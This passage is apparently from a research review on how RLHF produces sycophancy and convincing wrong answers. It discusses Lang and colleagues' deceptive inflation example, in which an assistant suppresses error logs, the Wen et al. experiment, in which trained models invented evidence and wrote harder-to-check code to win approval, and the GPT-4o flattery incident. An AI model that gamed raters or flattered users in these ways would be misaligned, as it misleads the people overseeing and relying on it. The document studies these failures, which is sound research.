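*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes raters who want a good result but see only part of what happened. That analysis better fits the woman who asked an open question. The mixed-pair bias doesn't apply to her case because no answer agrees or disagrees with her.

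In their model, an AI system goes through a sequence of states, such as the steps of installing some software. The rater sees only observations, such as a log file, and forms a belief about which states produced them. The sequence's true quality is $G$, and the quality the rater expects, given the observations, is $G_{\text{obs}}$. If developers assume that the rater saw everything and collect unlimited comparisons, they will learn $G_{\text{obs}}$ (up to a constant) and train the policy to maximize it.

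In one example, an assistant has to install CUDA, a software package for graphics processors. It can skip the job, attempt it with normal logging, or attempt it while suppressing error messages. An empty log could mean that the assistant skipped the installation or that it failed and hid the errors.

In an invented example, a successful installation is worth 3 to the user, a visible failure −1, a hidden failure −2 and no attempt 0, and half of installations succeed. Normal logging is then worth 1 on average, and hiding errors only 0.5. But a user who sees an empty log and thinks there is a 20% chance it conceals a failure will value it at −0.4, so hiding errors looks worth $(3 - 0.4)/2 = 1.3$. Training on this user's ratings would favour hiding errors, as would training on the ratings of any user who put that chance below 50%. Lang and colleagues calculated such thresholds for simulated users,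 and in the CUDA example their trained agents switched behaviour exactly where the theory predicted.

A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if the rater, on average, overestimates its results more than those of the best possible policy, and also rates it higher. The definition doesn't require any intention to deceive.

The other failure is *overjustification*, in which the rater underestimates the results less, but the results are worse. The paper's example is an assistant installing NumPy, a Python library, whose normal log shows nothing when the installation succeeds. If the user suspects that an empty log means the assistant skipped the job, the assistant gets a higher rating by printing a long log that the user would rather not see. In a chat, the equivalent might be a correct answer with several paragraphs of unnecessary proof.

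Lang and colleagues prove that these two failures are the only possibilities. Assume that the same events always produce the same observations. If the policy that looks best isn't truly best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best, then the one that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reasoning rests on an identity:

$$\text{apparent value} - \text{true value} = \text{overestimation} - \text{underestimation}$$

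Moving from the truly best policy to the one that looks best raises the apparent value and lowers the true value, so the left side grows. The right side can grow only if overestimation goes up or underestimation goes down. For answers that are simply right or wrong, the identity becomes

$$\text{approval} - c = (1-c)f - c(1-t)$$

with $c$, $f$ and $t$ as before: the share of answers that are correct, and the shares of wrong and correct answers that raters approve. Overestimation is then the share of all answers that are wrong but approved.

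Developers could try to correct for what raters can't see. When Lang and colleagues gave the learning algorithm an accurate model of the simulated user's beliefs, it found the best policy in three of four test cases. But this correction can't always work. For example, a successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so comparing more of these logs wouldn't show how much the user minds the suppression.

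The training record also can't show whether the approved answers are correct. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study training with an automatic checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. They prove that the full record of prompts, answers and verdicts would look statistically the same if all the accepted answers were correct. Detecting the errors requires outside information, such as an audit of some accepted answers. The argument seems to apply to human raters too when their approvals are the only evidence of correctness.

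Lang and colleagues' model covers information that the rater never receives, so applying their result to the woman's invented X-ray study also goes slightly beyond the model. She could look the study up, and so could a paid rater with enough time. But if they don't, the effect on the rating is much the same as if the source were unavailable.

### The mistaken rater fits both accounts

The two conditions overlap more than the examples suggest. Shapira and colleagues offer two reasons why raters might favour agreement. A rater may share the user's misconception and believe the agreeing answer is true, or may know better but prefer it because it is more supportive or saves the user embarrassment.

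A rater who shares the misconception looks much like a rater in Lang and colleagues' model, which doesn't require the rater's beliefs to be reasonable or to come from any particular source. Anna, who starts out 70% sure that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, overestimates any answer that confirms it. She wants the truth but misjudges which answers are true, as Ben did when the invented study persuaded him. On this reading, which neither paper proposes, sycophancy towards a sincerely mistaken rater is a form of deceptive inflation and, like sophistry, comes from an error that the rater can't see.

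The supportive rater, by contrast, sees the error and rewards the answer anyway. This rater does not overestimate whether the answer is true, so more time, better sources or expert knowledge would not change the choice. Whether sycophancy and sophistry have one cause therefore depends a good deal on how much of the bias towards agreement comes from mistaken raters and how much from supportive ones.

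### How closely real training follows the formula

Theorem 1 assumes that training reaches the exact optimum and can set the probabilities for each prompt independently. Theorems 4 and 5 also assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can assign any score to any answer. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that deployed systems only approximate these conditions.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, tested the weak-pressure version on formatting. They retrained reward models to pay more or less for features such as headings, lists and closing summaries. Before any reinforcement learning, they used the covariance between each feature and the change in reward to forecast what the policy would do, and then they carried out 54 training runs. After 200 steps, they had correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes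 for which the forecast had been consistent, and explained 82% of the variation in the responses. (They left out two of the eight edited reward models, under a rule fixed in advance, because answers kept running to the length limit.)

This is good evidence for the formula, though it comes from a small model and from formatting rather than falsehoods. It also shows two limits. The policies stopped at about half the change that the exact optimum implies. Wang and colleagues also forecast the gap between the training score and the judgment of stronger reward models. Their forecast ranked the edits almost perfectly over the first 30 steps, but by step 200 the order of the planted edits had reversed. A covariance measured at the start is therefore a poor guide to quality after a long run, which fits the woman's case, where correctness rises before it falls.

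The assumption that prompts are independent matters more for sycophancy. Soubki and colleagues trained versions of a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic with a hint in the prompt, such as "Another person suggested D." They rewarded only correct answers, so agreeing with a wrong hint earned nothing. They then tested each version on 512 questions, each with two different wrong hints, and measured how often the answer switched to match the hint. Versions whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint.

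Following the hint was correlated with being correct across the training questions, and the habit carried over to questions where the hint was wrong, even though no rater in this experiment favoured agreement. The mixed-pair condition doesn't capture this because it covers only prompts where the user is mistaken and treats each one separately. Users who state a view are probably right quite often, so even a reward that measures correctness perfectly could produce some sycophancy. This cause would have no obvious counterpart in Lang and colleagues' account, since nothing is hidden from whoever assigns the reward.

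Shared parameters could also make convincing falsehoods grow faster than the formula predicts. When an answer citing an invented study and a correct answer score the same, the formula keeps their ratio fixed. But in a neural network, an update that changes one kind of answer also changes others. Moya and colleagues derive conditions under which updates favour correct answers over rejected ones, and favour errors that the checker accepts even more. In their experiment with a language model, the checker's reward rose while correctness fell.

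### Predictions that would separate one cause from two

If a model became both more sycophantic and more sophistic during RLHF, that would not show that raters reward both traits for the same reason. Optimization strengthens any trait that scores well, so two such traits will increase together even if raters reward them for different reasons.

A better test would give raters the correct answer before they compare an agreeing reply with a correcting one. If sycophancy comes mainly from mistaken raters, the mixed-pair bias towards agreement should largely disappear, along with the advantage of invented evidence on prompts that state no view. If it comes from supportive raters, the advantage of invented evidence should shrink but the bias towards agreement should remain.

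Changing who rates the answers should have the opposite pattern of effects. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. If they are right, having someone else judge them should reduce sycophancy without changing the advantage that answers gain from invented evidence.

Training experiments could also separate the causes. One group of policies would learn from well-informed raters who reward supportive agreement, and another from hurried raters who judge answers to prompts that contain no opinions. If the causes are separate, the first group should agree more without inventing more evidence, and the second should invent more evidence without agreeing more. If each group picked up both habits, that would suggest the models had learned something more general about winning approval. Researchers could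 then look for it inside the network, using the method by which Vennemeyer and colleagues separated agreement from praise. They could check whether adding the direction for agreement also makes the model's false answers more convincing to users who have stated no view.

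## What preference data rewards when the rater already has a view

RLHF can teach sycophancy most directly through raters who prefer answers that agree with a false view. Researchers have found this preference in public comparison data and in reward models, but it is fairly weak on average and depends a lot on who is rating. Much of the agreement that raters reward is with correct views, and models sometimes defer to users for reasons that don't involve human raters.

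### A regression on 15,000 comparisons

Sharma and colleagues began with 15,000 comparisons from hh-rlhf, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowd-workers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the beliefs the user had expressed. A feature scored +1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if answer B did, and 0 if they were level. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to predict which answer the crowd-worker had chosen:

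$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i}}$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the pair's score on feature $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight the regression gives that feature. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, except that the difference in reward is now a weighted sum of the feature scores. The regression was Bayesian, with a prior that favored weights near zero. It correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices in held-out comparisons, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

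No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest features, although an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. GPT-4's instructions described authoritative answers as confident or forceful and said they "may not adequately express nuance", so these raters also rewarded a tone that sophistry can use. Other things being equal, they rewarded truthfulness too.

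Optimization can magnify this small, six-point preference. A 56% chance of winning corresponds to a reward lead of 0.24. If a model initially agrees 30% of the time and agreement has that reward lead, the covariance formula gives 35% agreement at $\beta = 1$ and 59% at $\beta = 5$.

The regression is seriously limited because it assigns one average weight to matching the user, whether the user was right or wrong. A good answer to someone who asks for vegetarian recipes should match that preference, so the weight reflects both good service and sycophancy. Controlling for truthfulness helps only where GPT-4 could tell which answer was more truthful.

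### Optimizing against the Claude 2 reward model

Sharma and colleagues also tested the effect of selecting answers with a reward model. For each prompt, they sampled up to 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3 and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest. They measured whether feedback on an argument became more positive when the user claimed to like it, and how much the user's suggested answer changed the model's accuracy. They also had the model analyze famous poems that the user had credited to the wrong poet, and counted how often it repeated the mistake without correcting it.

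Choosing from more answers made the model less likely to adopt a user's suggested answer or repeat a user's misattribution of a poem. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model repeated misattributions and gave slanted feedback more often. In an older assistant trained against a different reward model, slanted feedback and adoption of the user's answers increased, while repetition of misattributions showed no clear trend.

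The same reward model therefore reduced one kind of sycophancy in one procedure and increased it in another. The covariance formula allows for this because the covariance depends on both the answers the starting policy produces and their scores. Unlike choosing among finished answers, training can also carry behavior from one prompt to another.

For comparison, the researchers made a less sycophantic reward model by placing a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asks for honest answers and the assistant promises them. The ordinary reward model consistently selected more sycophantic answers than this one under best-of-N sampling. Both were the same network, so the ordinary scores evidently did not make full use of what the network could detect about honesty.

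Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have caused part of it. Sharma and colleagues argue that a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy would have removed it during reinforcement learning, which did not happen. Their evidence supports this argument better than the stronger claim that human feedback creates sycophancy.

### Reward tilt from prompt to prompt

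Shapira and colleagues also measured *reward tilt*, their term for the reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers. They took factual questions with known answers and wrote prompts in which the user was mistaken. In some prompts the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, and in others the user challenged the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers under instructions to endorse the user's mistake and 64 under instructions to correct it. Publicly available reward models then scored all 128. On most prompts, the average correction scored higher than the average agreeing answer. The agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and slightly more often when the user challenged an earlier answer. This proportion was similar across question sets and reward models.

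They next sorted the prompts by the sign of their tilt and ran best-of-N sampling with a different model, which had no instructions to agree or disagree. As N grew, this model agreed more often on the positive-tilt prompts and less often on the negative-tilt ones. Across all prompts, the model also agreed more often with PPO training than without it.

Reward scores both sorted the prompts and picked the answers, which makes the sorting result less impressive. The result still shows that a tilt measured on staged answers carries over to answers a model writes on its own. The experiment can't establish where the tilt came from, because it starts with finished reward models and doesn't examine the people whose choices were used to train them.

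A positive tilt on a minority of prompts can do considerable harm without raising the average rate of agreement. Suppose a model agrees 30% of the time on each of 100 prompts, and the tilt is +1 on 35 prompts and −1 on the other 65. These tilts are invented, and the example assumes that every answer of the same kind gets the same score. At $\beta = 1$, agreement rises to 54% on the 35 prompts and falls to 14% on the 65. The overall rate drops slightly, from 30% to 28%, even though the model has become much worse on about a third of the prompts. This may help explain why Sharma and colleagues got mixed results from averages.

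### How much of the agreement was warranted

*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, examines whether claims deserved agreement when raters wanted a model to agree with them. The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets (hh-rlhf, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment) and kept those in which the user made a claim. In Community Alignment, which was designed to study differences in values, annotators in five countries chose among four answers.

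A language model labelled each claim as valid, invalid, contested or one of several other types, and rated each answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In a check on 299 examples, it matched the majority view of three of the researchers 92% of the time. The *agreeability gap* is the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

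| User's claim | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1% | +11.5% | +3.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

The overall gaps are small partly because the two answers were often equally agreeable. When one answer was more agreeable, it won about 59% of the time in both hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena, and just over 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

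In hh-rlhf, the gap was more than four times as large for valid factual claims as for invalid moral ones. This suggests that a good part of the effect Sharma and colleagues found in the same dataset was warranted agreement. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups differ in subject as well as validity. The eight kinds of claim the Meta researchers highlight also don't include invalid factual ones, such as the claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis.

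The researchers conclude that their data weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because raters generally prefer agreement. That seems right about the average, but raters who are indifferent to agreement are also a problem. A rater who always wanted false claims corrected would produce a strongly negative gap on invalid claims. About 70% of all Community Alignment comparisons were ties, so if ties are as common among invalid moral claims, the gap for those claims could have been as low as −30%. The actual gap was −2.3%, so these ratings would train a reward model to favor corrections only very slightly, while Chatbot Arena's votes would train it to disfavor them.

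Warranted agreement can also mislead a reward model. If most users in a dataset are right, the model may learn that agreement is good in general and reward it even when users are wrong. The arithmetic experiment by Soubki and colleagues showed a policy making this kind of mistake, even though its reward measured correctness perfectly. The Meta study examined the preference labels without training any model on them, so it doesn't show how strongly a model would learn either lesson.

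### When the rater also wrote the prompt

The large gap in Chatbot Arena fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that reward models become more sycophantic under *author-coupled* labelling, in which raters judge answers to their own prompts. They reason that raters favour answers that match their beliefs. A rater who sincerely stated a misconception in the prompt believes it, but a rater who didn't write the prompt may not.

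Suppose people who believe that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis choose the agreeing answer 70% of the time, while people who don't believe it choose it 40% of the time, perhaps because it sounds kinder. If the authors rate the answers, agreement wins 70% of comparisons. If strangers rate them and 30% of strangers share the belief, agreement wins

$$0.3 \times 70\% + 0.7 \times 40\% = 49\%$$

A reward model trained on the authors' ratings would score agreement 0.85 higher than the alternative, while one trained on the strangers' ratings would score it about 0.04 lower. If the model initially agreed 30% of the time, training at $\beta = 1$ would raise agreement to 50% with the first reward model and lower it to 29% with the second. But if 90% of strangers shared the belief, agreement would win 67% of comparisons, and training would still raise it to about 47%. So using independent raters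 should help less the more popular a misconception is.

The Meta figures offer some indirect evidence. In Chatbot Arena, where voters judge answers to questions they typed themselves, the preference for agreement grew from 7.8% on low-stakes claims to 16.3% on high-stakes ones. In hh-rlhf, where *From Preference Data to Personalization* describes the crowd-workers as taking a simulated user role, it shrank from 12.5% to 2.9%. Perhaps people want agreement more when the stakes are their own, and playing a user does not attach them to a view in the same way.

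This reading is speculative. The datasets differ in their prompts, instructions and raters, and the overall gap is slightly larger in hh-rlhf than in Chatbot Arena. A proper test would show the same pairs of answers to the person who wrote each prompt and to a stranger, then train a separate reward model on each set of choices.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down in a chat product are rating answers to their own prompts. OpenAI added these clicks as a reward signal in an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened in unusual detail.

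OpenAI finished rolling out the new version of GPT‑4o on 25 April 2025. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI knew that something was wrong, and staff changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement that OpenAI published first.

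OpenAI first said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer explanation was more cautious. The update combined several changes, including the new reward signal, better use of memory and fresher training data, and each had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

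A change in weighting can have this effect even if neither signal changes. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction one point above an agreeing answer, while users' clicks score the agreeing answer two points above the correction. If clicks make up 20% of the total reward, the correction still leads by 0.4 points. At 40%, the agreeing answer leads by 0.2. (OpenAI did not publish its actual weights.)

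OpenAI's tests before launch also relied heavily on users' approval. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with other users', people seemed to like the update. The company's automated evaluations generally looked good, though none of those used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well. If users like agreement, an A/B test will favour a sycophantic model for the same reason that training on their clicks does, so it adds little protection.

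This is the best-documented case of user approval contributing to sycophancy in a deployed product, but the evidence is OpenAI's own early assessment of its mistake. OpenAI changed several things at once and did not report the effect of removing each one. Its account makes it plausible that the clicks played an important part, but does not show how much of the behaviour they caused.

### Judges with instructions to be supportive

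Replacing human raters with an AI judge would remove the self-interested user, but the judge's instructions can still lead it to reward agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* tested this with rubrics, the written criteria a language model uses to grade answers. The researchers chose 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, because they seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. They then asked Claude Opus to write a rubric for each, without mentioning sycophancy.

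Some of the rubrics rewarded sycophancy anyway. The one for social harmony favored answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A judge that follows this rubric behaves like the supportive rater in the previous section, even if it has no misconception itself.

The researchers trained separate copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with each rubric and with a matching rubric that prioritized the opposite value. After 1,000 training steps, models trained with the original rubrics agreed inappropriately on 39.88% of test prompts, compared with 36.93% for models trained with the opposite ones. The gap of 2.95 percentage points is modest, but it was in the same direction for all 20 values. It grew steadily during training, from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.66 after 500, and had not levelled off by the end.

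Twenty randomly chosen values produced gaps in both directions. So the experiment shows that well-meaning criteria can teach sycophancy, but not how often developers make this mistake. A model trained with a neutral judge agreed inappropriately 37.89% of the time, so most of this small model's sycophancy did not depend on the choice of rubric.

### Telling the model about the user

A model can also become more agreeable after training. Many assistants place a stored profile or earlier conversations before the user's latest message, and the Meta researchers tested the effect on 14 models. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to draw inappropriate agreement, each tailored to one of 953 invented people. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that person directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average.

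All 14 models became more agreeable, but the increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of the wrong person made little difference, so the extra text alone did not cause the increase. A long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced inappropriate agreement, while conversations involving an invented person raised it by roughly two points, even when someone else was asking.

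The profile also had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the final message. With about 32,000 tokens of science and mathematics in between, agreement was 2.42 points above the level with no added context.

These changes appeared in finished models, so no rater's choice in the experiment explains them, though training may have taught the models to adapt to their users. The experiment was also a test of sensitivity, with invented users and purpose-built messages, and the effects might be smaller for real users with sparse or inaccurate profiles. OpenAI similarly said it had seen ChatGPT's memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

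### Sycophancy as updating on context

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that factual sycophancy is largely a failure of in-context updating, the generally useful process by which a model revises its answers using new information in the prompt. On their account, the model gives an unsupported claim too much weight, and would often do so even if the claim came from someone other than the user.

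The researchers tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly when nobody expressed an opinion. They then added to each prompt a claim that one wrong option was right, using the wrong option that another model judged most plausible, and varied who made the claim.

Users influenced the models more than neutral third parties did, but much less than apparently credible sources, such as experts or reference works. The models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave that source a better record of accuracy. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answers switched to the source's answer more often than the user's. A model optimized only to please the user should have done the opposite.

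Guo and colleagues similarly report that their models gave in more often when the user's suggestion was plausible and when the user seemed to be an expert. Both are sensible reasons to reconsider an answer, although every suggestion in their experiment was wrong.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad also tested whether the audience matters. In one condition, they told the models that the user would see the answer and might respond. In another, they told them that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false belief changed the answers by similar amounts in both conditions. They checked separately that the models understood who would be reading.

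This is good evidence against the idea that these models work out whom they need to please before answering each question, but weaker evidence against training on approval as the original cause. The prompts in both conditions said that only factual correctness would count towards the score, which removed much of the incentive to please anyone. And a model that has learned to give users' opinions too much weight would probably keep doing so even when the user won't see the answer. Rater preferences might also explain why users had more influence than neutral strangers, which general updating does not explain so easily.

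A model that scores well on a sycophancy test because it rarely adopts users' suggestions may also be rejecting good information. In a comparison where half of the suggested answers were correct, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 did so 78%, which makes Opus 5 look far better. When the suggestion came from a source described as reliable, the figures were 27% and 98%, so Opus 5 was also much less willing to accept good information.

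Sycophancy and responsiveness to justified correction seem to depend partly on the same weights. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad identified a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy in open-source models and set them to zero. Sycophancy fell substantially and the models largely kept their other abilities, but they became less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. A model can therefore score low on sycophancy because it judges claims well or because it rarely changes its answers, and only a test that includes justified corrections can distinguish the two.

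## The experiment on convincing wrong answers, and the dispute over it

The best-known evidence that RLHF produces sophistry comes from a single experiment, in which Wen and colleagues trained small models on stand-ins for human approval and then paid people to judge the answers. People accepted wrong answers much more often from the trained models than from the same models before training. But other researchers later found that the models had been trained without the information needed to answer most of the reading questions, so the result is weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF than it first seemed.

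### Two tasks and three rewards

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Three to five people with no time limit had determined the right answer to each question. Wen and colleagues cut the four options to two, keeping the right answer and the wrong option with the most votes. The model had to choose one and write an argument for it. The programming problems came from APPS, a benchmark of algorithmic puzzles.

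For the reading task, the researchers started from Llama 2 7B and used 531 examples to teach it to answer and argue. For programming, they started from DeepSeek-Coder 7B and 2,148 reference solutions. They then trained both models with PPO.

The reading experiment was run twice, with different reward models. The *task-specific* one was trained on people's verdicts, made without a time limit, on arguments by humans and GPT-4 about questions of this kind. The *general* one was trained on 38,716 comparisons by visitors to Chatbot Arena. The programming experiment used the two-test reward described earlier, in which a test counted as simple if many of the starting model's programs passed it.

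The raters for QuALITY were 35 native English speakers from the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. Wen and colleagues had hired 45 people for QuALITY and 20 for the programs, but dropped those who did badly in a training round, including some who always accepted the model's arguments. The people who stayed were probably harder to fool than typical annotators.

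For each dataset, the raters judged the model's answers to 250 questions, both before and after RLHF. They did not know which version had written an answer, and nobody saw the same question twice. Raters earned $3 for a correct verdict on a reading question and $1.50 for a mistaken one.

### Where the extra approval came from

| Training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
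|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| QuALITY, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three setups while correctness hardly improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how policies respond to rewards, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the general reward. It accepts the experiment's findings without questioning them. After task-specific training, the raters were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

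The error rate counts wrong answers that raters approve and right answers that they reject. Together with the change in approval, it shows how much of the extra approval went to wrong answers:

$$\Delta(\text{wrong but approved}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Delta\text{approval} + \Delta\text{error} - \Delta\text{correct}\big)$$

With the general reward, this is $(9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8)/2 = 9.3$, so wrong answers account for 9.3 of the 9.4 points. In programming, they account for nearly all of the gain if correctness did not change.

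The task-specific result is stranger, because better arguments should have helped right answers too. If correctness stayed level there as well, approval of wrong answers rose by almost 11 points and approval of right answers fell by almost 5. Some of this may be sampling noise, because the researchers chose the questions unevenly and reweighted the verdicts afterwards.

The researchers calculated the false positive rate only on questions that both versions of the model had got wrong, about 100 in each setup, which makes it the most informative figure in the reading experiment. Each question had only two options, so both versions had given the same wrong answer. The raters were therefore judging the same false claim with two different arguments for it, and they accepted it far more often when the trained model wrote the argument.

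The effect appeared in most raters, not just a few gullible ones. In the reading task, 71% of raters made more mistakes on the trained model's answers than on the starting model's with the task-specific reward, and 76% did with the general reward. In programming, 90% did. Statistical tests on the raters' individual changes gave p-values of 0.003 for both reading setups and a weaker 0.049 for programming, which had ten raters.

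Lack of effort does not explain it either. The readers used their full three minutes for both models, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The readers also reported 100% confidence more often when they were wrong. The programmers mostly went no higher than 75%, perhaps because they knew how easy it is to miss a bug.

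### How wrong answers became harder to reject

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence. The starting model's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or supported the other option. Raters found the trained model's inventions more convincing, as with the made-up statistics about open-access journals described earlier. The trained model also selected real quotations that seemed to support a false answer, so checking that a quotation appears in the passage does not expose the error.

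The trained model was also more consistent. In one example, the starting model began by defending option A and ended up defending B, and the rater noticed. The trained model tended to stay on one side, and its fallacies were less obvious. One question was how hybrid open-access journals, which charge readers for only some articles, differ from full open-access journals. The trained model wrote that authors can pay a hybrid journal to make an article free, that this is "green" open access, and that full open-access journals must therefore use the "gold" kind. The conclusion does not follow, but the rater found the logic reasonable.

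The programming cases are easier to measure. One problem gives a list of 1s and −1s and asks whether the list can be reordered so that a given stretch sums to zero. The starting model put its main check in a separate, clearly named function, and the rater found the mistake there. The trained model wrote nested loops with no separate functions, and its program passed every test the rater wrote. However, that program passed only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the one whose mistake the rater caught.

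The trained model's wrong programs generally had fewer functions and more branching. They also contained fewer of the mistakes that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Raters who could not follow the code had to rely on testing, and these programs often passed all three to five tests a rater wrote.

The code measurements describe the incorrect programs as a group. The account of the reading tactics is based on examples that Wen and colleagues picked and on raters' comments, so it shows what some misleading arguments looked like but not how common each kind was.

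### Why agreement with the rater does not explain the results

A sycophantic model needs some sign of what the person thinks, and this model had none. Its prompts did not include a user's opinion, and the researchers assigned questions to raters at random, so the model could not tailor an answer to the person who would judge it.

The raters may still have favoured an option before they read the argument. Wen and colleagues did not ask them, and the wrong option was by design the one that had tempted the most people. A model could therefore have raised its approval by choosing tempting options more often, which would be a kind of agreement with the average reader. This cannot explain the increase in the false positive rate, because both versions had chosen the same wrong option. In terms of Anna and Ben, the raters' priors were the same on average in both conditions, so the increase came from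 how strong the argument looked or how easily they could find the error.

If the trained model had been sycophantic, appealing to what raters already believed, its advantage should have come mostly from raters who leaned towards the wrong option. The experiment could have tested this by asking raters for a first guess before showing them the argument, but it didn't. The test would hardly apply to programming, because a rater who has just opened an unfamiliar program has no belief about it for the model to appeal to.

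### The passage that was missing from training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll wanted to build on this experiment by replacing the human feedback with AI feedback. They instead wrote a critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), for the blog-post track of ICLR, the machine-learning conference that had published the original paper.

When they ran the original code with the general reward, reward rose and accuracy slipped, as in the original experiment. But they also noticed that their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. Wen and colleagues had not known that the starting model they released answered B 88.5% of the time. If the right answer is equally likely to be A or B, a model that always answers B is right half the time without reading anything.

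One explanation is that the code cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before giving it to the policy. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o both versions of each passage and asked whether the shortened one was still enough to answer the question. For about 86–88% of the examples, GPT-4o judged that it was not. GPT-4o can make mistakes, but it answered over 90% of the questions correctly from the full text, so the estimate is probably close.

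This left little room for accuracy to improve. A model that correctly answered every question that could be answered from its shortened passage, and guessed on the rest, would get only about 56 or 57% right. It might do somewhat better by choosing the more plausible-sounding option, and accuracy did improve when Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness in a control run. But since most of the questions couldn't be answered from the passages, the finding that correctness "barely increases" under RLHF is much less surprising.

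During PPO, both reward models received the question, the options and the policy's argument, but not the passage. The task-specific model had also been trained without it. Neither could check quotations, so an invented quotation could score as well as a real one. The raters in the human study did have the passage, which makes it more striking that they were convinced by the same arguments, although they had only three minutes to search it.

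Chandna and colleagues complain that the paper never mentions these omissions, which is nearly right. An appendix lists the inputs to the task-specific reward model without the passage. But the same list also leaves the passage out of the policy's inputs during reinforcement learning, even though the policy received part of it, so a reader could hardly have worked out what had happened.

### The rerun with the passage restored

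Chandna and colleagues then repaired the general-reward setup and trained again. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. This required a model that can read longer inputs, so they replaced Llama 2 7B with Llama 3.1 8B. They also rewrote the reward model's prompt and had the policy reason before choosing an answer, instead of choosing first and then justifying the choice.

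Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. Reward and correctness now increased together. The training curve in their appendix starts lower, at 36%, which is worse than guessing. They report that some early responses ran out of space before giving an answer, so a little of the improvement may come from the model learning to finish its responses. The improvement is too large for this to explain most of it. The model also stopped favouring one answer letter so heavily.

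To see what the passage contributed, they ran the new setup but cut the passage short for the policy and again withheld it from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full passage was evidently what allowed the model to learn to answer correctly.

It is less clear what removed the reward hacking, which Chandna and colleagues define as a rise in training reward together with a fall in true correctness. In one place they attribute the hacking entirely to the missing information. But in this last run the information was also missing and correctness did not fall, so the new model or the new prompts must have made some difference. They did not have the computing budget to test the two separately, since a single run took about three days on eight high-end graphics processors. They argue that the original result is fragile whichever change was responsible, because it disappeared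 with a different model or slightly more realistic prompts.

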